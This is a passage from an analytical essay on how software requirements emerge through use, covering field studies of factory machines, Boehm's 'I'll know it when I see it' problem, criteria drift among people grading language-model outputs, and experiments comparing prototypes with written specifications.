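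The remaining seven problems are different because other people were changing what the machines needed to do. The engineers who built the first supersonic aircraft did not know all the stresses it would meet, but they knew those stresses would not change halfway through the project. In a factory, people solving their own problems could change the requirements at any time. von Hippel (1992) explains in *Adapting Market Research to The Rapid Evolution of Needs for New Products* that people need a product for the part it plays in a larger system, so a change elsewhere in that system can create, alter or remove the need. For example, computer designers who switch from magnetic to optical disks stop needing magnetic sensors and start needing lasers.

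Von Hippel and Tyre think designers are very unlikely to get this kind of information in any other way. They are probably right about the profiler's designers and the thinner film, although the people who changed the film could have run a few sample boards through the profiler first. The claim is less clearly right about the "move it over" command, because a few operators who spent a day in the laboratory entering real board designs might well have tired of retyping coordinates. They would still have had to use the machine, but a prototype might have been enough.

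Where the causes are stable, von Hippel and Tyre advise firms to treat the first installation as part of development and allow for trial and error in the real setting. They say that "one can never get it right" where users keep learning, and that each version of a product is then an arbitrary point in a continuous process.

Their own data do not really establish "never". Most of the misfits that existed from the start came to light within a month of installation. Users asked for improvements based on what they had learned after that, but within a few months of installation, according to von Hippel. The first machines had been running for at least 18 months, so if learning produced new requirements at a steady rate, some of the five should have come in the second year. Later requests may have been too small to count, or nobody had diagnosed them yet. Five cases are too few to settle the question,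 but they look more like a burst of learning that fades than a steady process.

### How far the counts apply to software

The percentages are too imprecise to apply to other systems. The 22 problems are not a random sample of all such problems, and even if they were, the true share created by use could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. The share also differed between the machines, with use creating four of the placer's 13 problems but only one of the profiler's nine. Both machines belonged to one company and eventually succeeded well enough for it to copy them for other factories. Its engineers and operators could visit one another, so an outside contractor might have missed more unspoken requirements than these engineers did.

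The researchers also classified the problems afterwards, so hindsight may have made some look easier to prevent than they were. This is as much a worry here as it was with Ganssle's recollections, because logbooks and separate interviews protect against faulty memory but not hindsight.

The classification also depends on how deeply people diagnosed each problem. Von Hippel and Tyre acknowledge that when a machine needs adjusting too often, engineers can either make the adjustment easier or remove the need for it, and they say that they used whichever diagnosis the factory had acted on. In the "move it over" case the factory asked for an easier adjustment, so the requirement came from the users' experience. If the engineers had asked why the coordinates needed correcting so often, they might have found a cause that already existed when they designed the placer, and the problem would then have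 counted among the 15 preventable ones. With different diagnoses, the count of five use-created requirements could easily have been four, or perhaps six.

The general pattern is more likely to hold for software than the numbers are. The "move it over" request was about a software menu, and von Hippel says software developers had learned from painful experience that users often rejected programs that met the agreed specification, though he does not say how often. There is better evidence about problems that testers could have found but missed because there were too many possibilities to check. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017) attributes only 30% of the faults behind a set of software failures in the field to weak testing, and describes the other 70% as hard to reveal before release, mainly because there were too many combinations to test. Only two faults were impossible to test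 in-house. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) calls faults that are inherently hard to detect in-house "field-intrinsic". These are faults rather than missing requirements, but the difficulty is much the same as with the yellow boards, where a thorough search was possible in principle but too large to carry out.

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied changes engineers made to real requirements for the onboard software of seven spacecraft after launch, because of anomalies in flight. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, they write that engineers continue to discover requirements during and after deployment in many complicated, highly interactive or embedded systems. That counts against Ganssle's recollection that requirements for embedded systems hardly change, at least for machines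 that operate in conditions nobody can fully reproduce beforehand.

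## Recognising what one wants without being able to describe it

After retyping enough coordinates, the placer's operators could say exactly what they wanted from the engineers. People often cannot describe what they want, even when they have strong opinions about it. The clinic's practice manager wants a weekly overview that a doctor can read between patients. She cannot tell the analyst what it should look like, but when he spreads six printed layouts on her desk, she rejects four in under a minute.

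Someone who says "I'll know it when I see it" is claiming that she can judge examples reliably without being able to state the rule she is using. If the analyst shuffles the layouts and brings them back a week later, the manager should reject the same four. If she rejects a different four, her opinions don't give the firm a standard to build to.

The phrase "I know it when I see it" became famous through *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case about a French film. Justice Potter Stewart used it after declining to define hard-core pornography, and added that the film did not qualify.

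### Boehm's alternative to the complete list

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, shortened "I'll know it when I see it" to IKIWISI. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, Boehm (2000) named it as one of three developments that had unsettled the older approach to requirements, along with ready-made commercial software and rapid technical change. Developers had previously settled the requirements first and checked that they were complete, consistent, traceable and testable.

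His report of the same month, *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000), gives a typical case. Developers ask users which screen layout they need for a new decision-support system, and the users reply that they can't say but will know it when they see it. Boehm thinks that people generally cannot know the requirements for new interactive systems in advance.

Boehm proposed that developers work on the requirements, the design and a prototype at the same time, in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the people with a stake in the system compare alternatives, identify risks that could make the project fail, try to resolve them (often by building something) and decide whether to commit to another cycle. Risk also determines how much detail to write down. Developers should specify the interface between hardware and software precisely, because vagueness there is dangerous, but not screen layouts, because a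 precise description would commit them to a guess. Where people can know the requirements early and little will change, he said, failing to specify them completely is itself a risk.

His main example concerns users who *could* say what they wanted. In the early 1980s a government organisation hired the company TRW to build an information system for more than a thousand people. The contract required a response time of under one second, largely because of user surveys. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the software architects found that only a highly customised design with more than 25 small computers could achieve this, at a cost of nearly $100 million. TRW and the customer then built a prototype of the user interface and tested it. A response time of four seconds satisfied users 90% of the time, and a system that slow would cost $30 million.

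This is Boehm's own account of one project, and controlled comparisons are better evidence of whether prototypes generally work better than documents. The users may also have sincerely preferred a one-second response time, since nobody seems to have asked them whether it was worth another $70 million. But the case shows that a precise answer to a survey can be a worse guide than people's reactions to something they can try.

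Practitioners are less comfortable with the phrase. According to O'Reilly's *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a textbook chapter, it "chills the blood of business analysts", who imagine a team guessing at the right software while users keep telling them to try again. They have reason to worry, because ten independent yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 possible layouts, and a manager who only says "no" eliminates one at a time. She is far more useful if she can say that the column of cancelled appointments shouldn't be there. Boehm's method therefore needs users who can say at least something about why they dislike what they see.

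### Three explanations for the same remark

One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi pointed out that a witness who cannot describe a face can often assemble a good likeness from police pictures of noses and mouths. On this account, the manager had a standard all along but needed something other than words to express it.

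A simpler explanation is that recognition is easier than recall. Most people can recognise far more of the words on a list they read yesterday than they can write down from memory. The manager may know that doctors need to see which patients require an interpreter, and be able to say so, but not think of it when somebody asks her an open question.

The remaining possibility is that she had no standard for weekly overviews until she saw the first layout and formed a view in response to it. If the analyst had shown her a different layout first, she might have ended up wanting something else.

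All three explanations would lead her to say "I'll know it when I see it", so we can't use the remark to distinguish them. The analyst could run an experiment to do so. The analyst would give many managers a written list of possible criteria before they see any layouts, randomly assign which layouts each manager sees first, and later ask all the managers to judge the same set.

| Question | Poor recall | Tacit knowledge | Standard formed on seeing |
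|---|---|---|---|
| Can managers pick out, from the written list, the criteria that will predict their verdicts? | Yes | No, or only some | No |
| Do managers who started with different layouts judge the common set alike, on average? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do they give the same verdict when the same layout comes back? | Yes | Yes | Only once the standard has settled |

The results would still need careful interpretation, because a mediocre layout looks better after three terrible ones, even to someone with a settled standard. The analyst should therefore leave a gap before showing the common set. A manager may also learn a fact rather than form a taste. For example, she may reject small type for the first time after seeing that a full week on one page holds 300 bookings, although she has always wanted doctors to be able to read the page.

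The explanations have different consequences for Humphrey's principle. With poor recall or tacit knowledge, people already have requirements that they haven't stated. Designers could find these before anyone uses the system, with a checklist for poor recall and a set of examples for tacit knowledge. Use creates a requirement only if people form their standard when they see the example.

All of this assumes a single judge. *Developing groupware for requirements negotiation*, which describes work at Boehm's research centre, argues that users, customers, managers and developers have different expectations and must negotiate, so there is no complete set of requirements waiting to be discovered. The receptionists may instantly recognise one booking screen as good and the auditors may recognise a different one, and the clinic then has no standard until they agree.

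### Finding the need and the solution together

People can also discover that they want something when they were not looking for anything. Von Hippel and von Krogh, in the 2016 essay that introduced need–solution pairs, imagine an employee wandering around a trade show who stops at a stand for payroll software. He had not thought his firm had a payroll problem, but after seeing the program he decides that the firm has one and that the program might fix it.

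Their real example is the rolling suitcase. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport on the way home from Aruba. At customs he saw a worker effortlessly rolling a heavy machine on a wheeled skid, and told his wife that this was what luggage needed. Back at work he took the casters off a wardrobe trunk, mounted them on a large suitcase and attached a strap to pull it by.

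Von Hippel and von Krogh picture needs and solutions as two landscapes. Height on the first is the benefit of meeting a need, and height on the second is the cost of a solution. A need–solution pair links a point on one to a point on the other, and it is viable if the benefit at least equals the cost. Conventional problem solving fixes the need first and then searches for solutions, which can rule out better pairs. For example, a firm that asks for a cheaper way to make chemical X will probably not hear that it could redesign its process and stop using X. Someone who comes across a pair only has to check whether that need and that solution fit her situation, and she can call her old arrangement a problem only in retrospect.

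Von Hippel and von Krogh think that people often find solutions without first formulating a problem, but admit that they have "no evidence beyond illustrative examples". The examples are not very strong either. They invented the payroll employee, and Sadow was hauling heavy luggage at the time, so it is hard to believe that he had no problem in mind. He was also 85 when a newspaper printed his recollection, four decades after the event. To test the conjecture, they suggest that researchers start from the changes a department has made, rather than from its list of problems, and trace each one back to see whether anybody formulated a problem first. They say the conjecture should be abandoned if people turn out not to find solutions in this way.

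*Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals* (Stock-Homburg, Heald, von Hippel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied how freely ordinary people could reason about what objects might be for. It compared how often they found a solution to a problem they already had in mind with how often they recognised a need and its solution together, as a "need–solution pair". The pairs were more common than conventional solutions when the objects were unfamiliar and nobody had told the participants to solve a particular problem. Someone trying a new kind of software for the first time is in much the same position. The experiment shows that people can recognise a use for something before they have identified a problem, but not whether they already had the want or formed it when they encountered the object.

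### Criteria that change during grading

A language model can produce a hundred examples in minutes, but somebody has to judge which are good. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people do this with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a model's outputs. The developer picks criteria in plain English, and the tool writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

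Nine developers with experience of building on language models took part in a study by Shankar and colleagues. They all started from the same task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The developers had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to keep revising those criteria. The researchers named this *criteria drift*.

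Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote only "Nike", and wondered whether the second version was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said.

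The study contains signs of all three explanations. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen suggested criteria they wanted, and one of them mentioned getting writer's block, which sounds like poor recall. But a plausible suggestion can also create the wish it appears to match. Tacit knowledge may explain the trouble with hashtags. Two developers had the same written rule against them, but one did not want Nike extracted from "#Nike" at all, while the other only wanted the symbol removed. The relaxed rule about proper nouns looks most like a standard formed on seeing the outputs, although the two developers may have settled for what the model could manage.

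Shankar and colleagues infer that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. The study cannot establish that with nine participants and no comparison group. The task was also not the developers' own, so they may have begun with little idea of what they wanted. A team that had been extracting names from tweets for a year would surely already have a policy on hashtags. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because the developers were adapting them to whatever the model produced, but the sessions were too short to test this.

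Later researchers have measured drift more directly. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with the same control ideas in both. Any change in a person's rating of a control idea shows how far that person's standard has moved. The researchers subtracted this change from the second-wave ratings before asking whether a system tuned to the first wave had improved.

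The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Over that period, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for any given pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters also became harsher over time, though the site identifies voters by network address, so several people in one office could be counted as one voter.

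The votes do not show which criteria anyone was applying, so this is not quite a replication of criteria drift. Chen and colleagues also allow that voters may have become better at spotting flaws without changing what they would accept. Voting on the site was not the only cause, since people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI models in general improved. Voters' preferences between the two models in a pair were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The clinic's analyst would therefore probably get a more lasting answer by asking the manager which of two layouts is better than by asking whether one is good enough, though he eventually needs an answer to the second question too.

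Toolmakers now take criteria drift for granted. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for scoring text with a language model, and criticises several earlier tools for making users state their criteria at the start. Attune instead derives the criteria from examples, by finding what items with the same score have in common and how they differ from items with other scores. This design is a sensible response to criteria drift, but it does not confirm that drift occurs.

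### What people miss when they look at an example

The first version people see can narrow what they ask for afterwards. Von Hippel and von Krogh cite experiments on *functional fixedness*, in which people who had seen an object used in a familiar way struggled to use it in a new one. People who had learned a complicated way of solving a problem also tended to miss a simpler one. A manager whose first layout is a grid may well keep improving the grid and never ask for a short list of the day's exceptions. Showing her several quite different layouts at the start should help.

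People also react to what is easiest to see. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models' answers relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. They judged longer and more formally structured answers to be more complete and reliable. Most of the work in software is out of sight, and the programmers' blog Joel on Software estimates that the user interface accounts for only about 10% of it. The blog advises developers to assume that customers don't know what they want, and to design the product themselves after studying the field. Developers who follow that advice still have to learn from somebody about details such as the pencilled second names.

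An approval may also not last. Several of the developers who used EvalGen later changed grades they had already given. One twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades, so the recorded grades understated how much that developer's views had changed. In an office, the conditions also change. The manager approves a layout at a quiet desk, using invented patients who all have short names and one appointment each. On a Monday morning, with two phones ringing and a real week on the screen, a doctor cannot find her next patient, and the manager rejects the layout she had approved. An AI agent that shows its principal a preview before acting relies on the same kind of approval.

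## Experiments comparing prototypes with written specifications

Boehm's story about the one-second response time comes from a single project with nothing to compare it with. He had already helped run something closer to a fair test at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1982. Seven student teams each spent ten weeks writing the same small program, four from written specifications and three from prototypes. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt published the results in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984).

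The program was an interactive version of COCOMO, Boehm's method for estimating how much time and effort a software project will take. The estimate is based on the size of each component and 16 other ratings, such as the skill of the staff. The specifying teams wrote a requirements document and a design document as they developed the program. The prototyping teams instead had to have a prototype running by the halfway point. Every team also delivered a user's manual and a maintenance manual.

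The three investigators tried each program together, tried it again separately, and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. *Functionality* meant how useful its functions were, and *robustness* how well it guarded against crashes and lost data. *Ease of use* covered convenience and freedom from unexpected behaviour. *Ease of learning* covered how readily a newcomer could master the program with the help of its manual. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

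| Average per team | Specifying | Prototyping | Prototyping minus specifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program size (instructions) | 3,391 | 2,064 | −1,327 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | −259 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | −1.30 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | −1.24 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | +1.42 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | +1.18 |
| Total of the four scores | 18.17 | 18.23 | +0.06 |

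The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams, in about 45% less time. Both groups worked at nearly the same pace, 5.8 instructions an hour for the specifying teams and 6.3 for the prototyping teams, so most of the saving came from writing a shorter program. The prototyping teams' lower score for functionality suggests that their programs were shorter partly because they had fewer features. The specifying teams may have promised more features because adding one to a document takes only a sentence, while adding one to a prototype takes hours.

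The totals differ by only 0.06 points, but only when all four qualities have equal weight. The specified programs score higher if robustness counts double (23.30 to 22.12), and the prototyped programs score higher if ease of use does (22.90 to 21.42). The separate scores are therefore more useful than the totals. The specifying teams led by more than a point on functionality and robustness, and the prototyping teams led by more than a point on ease of use and ease of learning. This makes sense, because someone who has to write down what happens after a wrong entry will think about wrong entries, as the formal team at British Aerospace did about exceptional conditions, while someone who has to type the commands will notice that they are clumsy. Boehm and his co-authors recommended a mixture of the two methods for most large projects and many small ones.

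The experiment had only seven teams, which can be divided into groups of four and three in 35 ways. Even if all three prototyped programs had beaten all four specified ones on some quality, luck alone would produce that result about once in 35 tries. The groups also differed in experience from the start. Members of the prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming and 18 months of Pascal or a similar language, against 36 and 7 months for the specifying teams. Experienced programmers may well write shorter programs in less time whatever the method, but experience is a poorer explanation for the pattern of scores, since it is unlikely to make a program crash more.

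Berry and Wing (1984) proposed another explanation for why both methods work in *Specifying and Prototyping*. With either method, developers writing the final program are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time, and this may matter more than whether they first produced a document or a prototype. The UCLA experiment cannot test this idea because no team went straight to the final program.

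### The mixed teams at Aalborg

Mathiassen and colleagues wanted to know whether a team could combine the strengths of both methods. In 1990, at Aalborg University in Denmark, five graduate students formed two teams and built the COCOMO program again. They used Boehm's spiral model, which proceeds in risk-driven cycles. Seewaldt, who had worked on the first experiment, helped keep the second one similar.

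The two programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. Their total of about 28 is almost ten points above what either method achieved at UCLA. Mathiassen and colleagues decline to compare the absolute values, because too much had changed besides the mixing of the two methods. The Danish students had graphical workstations instead of terminals that displayed lines of text. They had fewer other courses, and they helped to design and evaluate the experiment, so they were probably less stressed and keener to do well. They also spent an average of 743 hours per team, more than twice as long as the prototyping teams at UCLA. Two of the three people who scored the programs had supervised the students.

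Mathiassen and colleagues therefore compare proportions and profiles instead. The mixed teams' scores were fairly even, with no weakness like the specifying teams' 3.25 for ease of use. But the researchers also conclude that the mixed teams' programs were "at least comparable" in quality on every property, which is the kind of absolute comparison they had just ruled out.

The two Aalborg teams both followed the spiral model, but one wrote 4.6 instructions an hour and the other 9.3. The averages for the three methods differed much less, ranging from 5.8 to 6.4. Who was on the team evidently affected speed more than which method they used.

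The students' diaries reveal more about discovery than the scores do. While dealing with the risks they had identified, the teams found new ones and changed their minds about the old ones. Sometimes they had to start another spiral alongside the current one. They judged risks mostly by intuition. So even though the program's formulas were in a published book, careful students kept encountering things they had not expected. However, the experiment did not count how many risks became requirements.

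Mathiassen and colleagues explain the benefit of mixing the two methods with the *principle of limited reduction*. Developers simplify to cope with complexity, but the simplified picture may not match the world, so they need to try things out. Doing so produces new information, which complicates the picture again and calls for more analysis. The clinic's rule of one patient per slot was a simplification of this kind. A trial at the reception desk would have exposed it, but would also have produced notes about late patients, families and interpreters that somebody had to turn into rules. The principle plausibly explains why neither method is enough alone, though nine student projects can only illustrate it, not test it.

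### Satisfied users and successful projects

Alavi (1984) combined a field study with a laboratory study to compare prototyping with the traditional sequence of phases, and asked users and developers what they thought. Prototyping made it easier for users and designers to communicate, but the designers found the work harder to manage and control. Users were more satisfied with the prototyped system. The results for accuracy, ease of use and usefulness of the output were inconclusive, although the UCLA investigators had seen the largest difference in ease of use. Satisfaction is also an ambiguous measure, because people who helped shape a system may like it better even if it doesn't fit their work better.

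For *An Empirical Evaluation of System Development Methodologies*, Palvia and Nosek (1990) sent a questionnaire to 300 data-processing professionals and received 65 usable responses. On a scale from 1 to 5 for early discovery of problems, prototyping averaged 4.286 and the traditional sequence 3.500. These ratings are opinions, not counts of problems. The decimals all fit a group of 13 or 14 people, which suggests that very few of the 65 rated prototyping.

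Hardgrave, Wilson and Eastman (1999), in *Toward a Contingency Model for Selecting an Information System Prototyping Strategy*, surveyed industry to find out when prototyping is associated with user satisfaction. Five factors mattered: how innovative the project was, how much the system affected the organisation, how much users participated, how many users there were, and how experienced the developers were with prototyping. Following several popular rules about when to prototype did not ensure success. The innovation factor is relevant here because Humphrey restricted his principle to new systems. But users can be satisfied with a system that lacks a great deal, as VisiCalc's buyers were.

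Prototypes and written specifications can be used together. Gomaa and Scott (1981), in *Prototyping as a Tool in the Specification of User Requirements*, were early advocates of building a prototype to write a better specification. *Software Prototyping*, a textbook account, also treats the prototype as a basis for specifying the production system. It cites Ince and Hekmatpour (1987) for the view that prototypes mainly serve to validate requirements, though developers can also use them to train users and to test the finished system. To test it, developers run the same cases on the prototype and the finished system and investigate any differences in the results, but this will not reveal a requirement that both miss.

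Case studies of individual projects offer more detail than experiments but less control. The largest collection is in *Rapid prototyping* by Gordon and Bieman (1995), who set out to refute the view that prototyping was a research topic rather than a workable method. Most of their 39 case studies describe successful uses of prototyping. According to *Further Reading*, a list in the handbook *Rapid Development*, 22 of the cases had already been published and the rest were anonymous. People are more likely to write up a project that went well, so the proportion of successes in such a collection is a poor guide to the next project's chance of success. The anonymous cases may have reduced this bias somewhat, because a firm can admit a failure more easily when it isn't named.

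*The Bottom Line on Evolutionary Prototyping*, in the same handbook, cites Gordon and Bieman's figure that letting a prototype grow into the final system cut development effort by 45 to 80%. It warns that effort can also rise if developers neglect the design or keep adding features. The low end of that range matches the saving at UCLA, so the student experiment may be one of the cases behind it. By contrast, Grønbæk (1989) studied nine projects that used prototypes and found that all nine ran well over budget and schedule, with one team giving up before finishing.

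In *Prototyping in industrial software projects*, Kieback, Lichter and colleagues (1992) describe five projects that took between two and 240 person-years. They conclude that prototyping improves both the product and the process, particularly when the system grows in stages and everyone involved knows what a prototype can't do. The range of sizes is useful because many of the other studies used student programs. But the five projects were not compared with similar ones that did not use prototypes, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from prototyping.

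In *Information Requirements Prototyping for Decision Support Systems*, Braunstein, Lauer and Doane (1991) studied systems that help managers make decisions in three large organisations. They argue that analysts often settle the structure of a manager's problem too early, which leaves no room for the manager to see it differently later. This bears more directly on Humphrey's principle than savings in effort do, because a manager who changes her idea of the problem may need information she had no reason to ask for before. The three cases illustrate this difficulty, but the researchers only suggest that prototyping would deal with it better.

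### Nobody counted the requirements

The COCOMO program was unlikely to reveal many emergent requirements, because Boehm's book already supplied the formulas and tables for its calculations. The calculations took up only 5 to 7% of the code. Most of what the teams had left to discover was in the user interface, which took up 67% of the code in the specifying teams' programs, 74% in the prototyping teams' and 75% at Aalborg. In this respect the program resembled a compiler, whose central task is defined in a document that doesn't settle how to make it convenient to use.

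The investigators who scored it were also unusual users. One of them had invented the method that the program carried out, and they presumably knew which teams had used prototypes. They were judging the programs, not using them to plan real projects over several months. A project manager who relied on the program might have wanted to compare this month's estimate with last month's, or to explain a doubtful figure to her director. Scores given after a trial could not capture such requirements.

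Nobody can infer the requirements from the scores, either. The prototyping teams' lead of 1.42 points for ease of use might reflect ten small requirements they noticed while running the prototype, one large one, or just greater skill at screen design. To find out, the investigators would have needed a log of what each team learned, when they learned it, and what somebody was doing at the time.

Even a team that built a prototype might not have learned much from it. Mayhew, in a paper also called *Software Prototyping*, describes prototyping sessions run by about thirty computing students. Each received a description of a small wholesaler of electrical appliances, had roughly three weeks to build a prototype, and then showed it to a representative of the firm, played by a tutor. Their teachers had told them beforehand to invite criticism. Most built the functions that were described most fully,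 because they could get those right, and spent the session demonstrating them. When the representative asked about something else, they typically replied that it wasn't ready yet and pointed to another function that worked.

The students were working for a grade, and Mayhew thinks this had much to do with their behavior. She fears that professionals behave the same way, since they too earn credit for getting things right. At another session she attended, a user suggested changes to a part of the design that had taken a lot of effort, and the designer, who was only supposed to watch, tried hard to suppress the suggestions. So when a prototype reveals few requirements, the users may have had few to reveal, or the developer may not have wanted to hear them. Researchers comparing methods have to record how people ran the sessions to distinguish between these explanations.

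### What a trial leaves out

People can discover requirements by using either a prototype or an installed system, but they learn much less from an afternoon's trial than from a year's work. Some requirements come from repetition. The operators of the component placer, for example, would not have minded retyping two coordinates once.

Other requirements depend on what people come to rely on. The clinic's receptionists began using the list of cancelled appointments to fill gaps only after it had been accurate for some weeks. In a trial the cancellations would have been invented, so the receptionists would have had no gaps to fill and no reason to ask which patients lived nearby. People also have more to lose with a real system and take fewer risks. A receptionist who books a patient into the wrong slot has to telephone the patient and apologise, and may then want a warning message, whereas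 a tester can ignore the mistake.

A trial also usually involves only a few people, whereas an installed system serves everyone who depends on it. New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles built an information system by developing a prototype into the finished product. When the system went into service, it responded so slowly that the resulting backlog left thousands of motorists driving with invalid registrations or licences (Carey, 1990). People could have known that the system needed to be fast without using it, but a clerk trying it alone would have had little chance to notice how slow it would be when the whole state relied on it.

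A trial can reveal some requirements that an installed system does not, because people trying a prototype know that it can still change and so have a reason to complain. Once the system is in place, people find ways around its faults and may stop mentioning them. The requirement is then unspoken again, as the pencilled second names were, and a study that relied only on complaints would miss it.

If users discover few new requirements in a prototype, that is weak evidence that few will emerge later. Discovering many is good evidence that the written specification was incomplete, but it does not show that people had to use the system to find what was missing, because better questions might have revealed the same requirements.

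### A direct test

A study that tested Humphrey's principle would have to count requirements in workplaces that depend on the system. Henderson and Ingraham (1982) took a step in this direction by comparing the information requirements that prototyping and a structured group discussion produced for a decision-support system. A full test would need to continue this comparison after installation, across many sites.

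Suppose sixty clinics are about to replace their paper diaries with the same firm's program. A lottery divides them into three groups of twenty. In the first group, analysts interview and observe the staff and write a specification. In the second, the analysts have the same number of hours but spend some of them on prototype sessions. The third group keeps its paper diaries for another year.

Before installation, the analysts seal a dated list of the requirements they have found at each clinic. A separate panel of experienced analysts then reads all the notes, with no time limit, and lists any further requirements it expects to emerge. The firm builds to the sealed lists. For the next year, observers visit all sixty clinics on the same schedule. They record each new requirement, the date, who noticed it and what that person was doing, and they also watch for workarounds that nobody complains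 about. Two people who do not know which method each clinic used then classify the requirements as unspoken, unrecognised, created by use or caused by outside change, and estimate the cost of meeting each one and of leaving it unmet.

Comparison with the clinics that keep their paper diaries makes the sorting much less dependent on hindsight. If the health authority introduces a new code, those clinics will hear about it too, so its appearance in all three groups shows that the change came from outside. If a receptionist with the new program asks to see which patients live nearby, an observer can ask receptionists with paper diaries how they fill a cancelled slot. The observer should not describe the new feature, because doing so might make them want it. If the paper-diary clinics already choose patients by distance, the requirement was probably unspoken. If none of them does, and the panel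 did not predict the requirement either, there is a strong case that use created it.

Humphrey's principle implies that costly, unlisted requirements will keep appearing in the clinics with the program, in both the prototype and specification groups. If Ganssle's view extends to clinics, most late surprises will be ones the panel found in the notes, and the analysts should have asked more questions. The difference between the two groups would show how many use-created requirements a prototype can reveal earlier. The two factory machines produced an average of 2.5 such requirements each. At that rate, twenty clinics would produce about 50, and if prototypes halved the number, the other twenty would produce about 25. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large unless a few talkative clinics made most of the requests.

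The study would have weaknesses. Observers who keep asking what is missing would prompt people to think of something, although this would happen in all three groups. Receptionists at different clinics may know one another and exchange ideas. A year is too short to tell whether new requirements eventually stop appearing. Few firms would pay for so much observation only to answer a question about specifications, but a firm that already installs one program in hundreds of clinics could run a cheaper version by choosing at random which clinics go first, sealing its analysts' lists, and recording the date and circumstances of every later request.

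## How a new tool changes the task it was built for

The clinic's program happened to have a list of cancellations, so the receptionists began using it to fill gaps, and then they wanted to see which waiting patients lived nearby. John Carroll, a psychologist who studied computer users at IBM, and his colleagues called this pattern the *task–artifact cycle*, where an artifact is anything people design, such as a tool or a program. In *Evaluation, Description and Invention* (1988), Carroll credits the idea to a paper he wrote with Robert Campbell. He returned to it with Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson in *The Task-Artifact Cycle* (1991).

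The cycle starts when designers study a task to find out what a tool has to do. The tool they build makes some actions easy and others awkward. *Integrating Task and Software Development for Object-Oriented Applications* (Rosson and Carroll, 1995) calls these effects "constraints or opportunities" for the task. People start to work differently, and their new way of working has its own requirements.

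Suppose the firm adds the distances. The receptionists start calling the nearest patients first, and two months later people in the outlying villages are waiting three weeks longer than people in town. The clinic now needs the program to show how long each patient has waited. The receptionists did not need that information to fill gaps before they began choosing patients by distance.

In simple feedback, the task stays the same. A receptionist who asks for larger print is still doing the same job, and the firm only has to make the program fit that job better. Such corrections could eventually run out. In the task–artifact cycle, however, a correction can change the job and so produce another requirement. The health authority's new booking code came from outside, so it belongs to neither process.

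These distinctions depend on what counts as a task, which specialists have never agreed on. *Task Analysis at the Heart of Human-Computer Interaction* cites definitions that range from producing a document to moving a cursor. Carroll says that any artifact "fundamentally alters the tasks for which it was designed". This claim is true of almost every tool, but not very interesting, if moving a cursor counts as a task, and it is often false if the task is "keep the clinic's appointments". A more useful test is whether people pursue a new aim or judge the result by a new standard. The change in the receptionists' task meets that test, but a new keyboard with the same layout would not have changed their task.

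### From ledgers to models

Before electronic spreadsheets, an accountant might write out a year's budget on ledger paper, carrying each month's closing balance into the next month. If February's rent went up, she had to recalculate eleven balances. VisiCalc did this for her as soon as she typed the new figure. Its first requirement came from a task accountants already had. Lewis and Rieman (1993), in *Task-Centered User Interface Design*, use the spreadsheet to warn designers who can't name a specific use for their idea. People later found unexpected uses for the spreadsheet, but it was first useful for the work it was expected to do.

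Once recalculation took no effort, the accountant could change a figure that wasn't wrong, such as raising the rent by 10% to see whether the firm would run out of money in August. Nardi and Miller, in *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development*, say that users found the automatically updating cells irresistible. People with no particular interest in computers voluntarily wrote formulas, which are small programs. People began using spreadsheets for mathematical modelling, beyond the financial uses that VisiCalc's creators had envisioned.

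VisiCalc's conceptual model, the basic idea of how a spreadsheet works, was the part that lasted. Winograd (1996), in *The Spreadsheet*, considers the program's commands and display unremarkable. A successor, Lotus 1-2-3, used the same model on the IBM PC and brought small computers into mainstream business.

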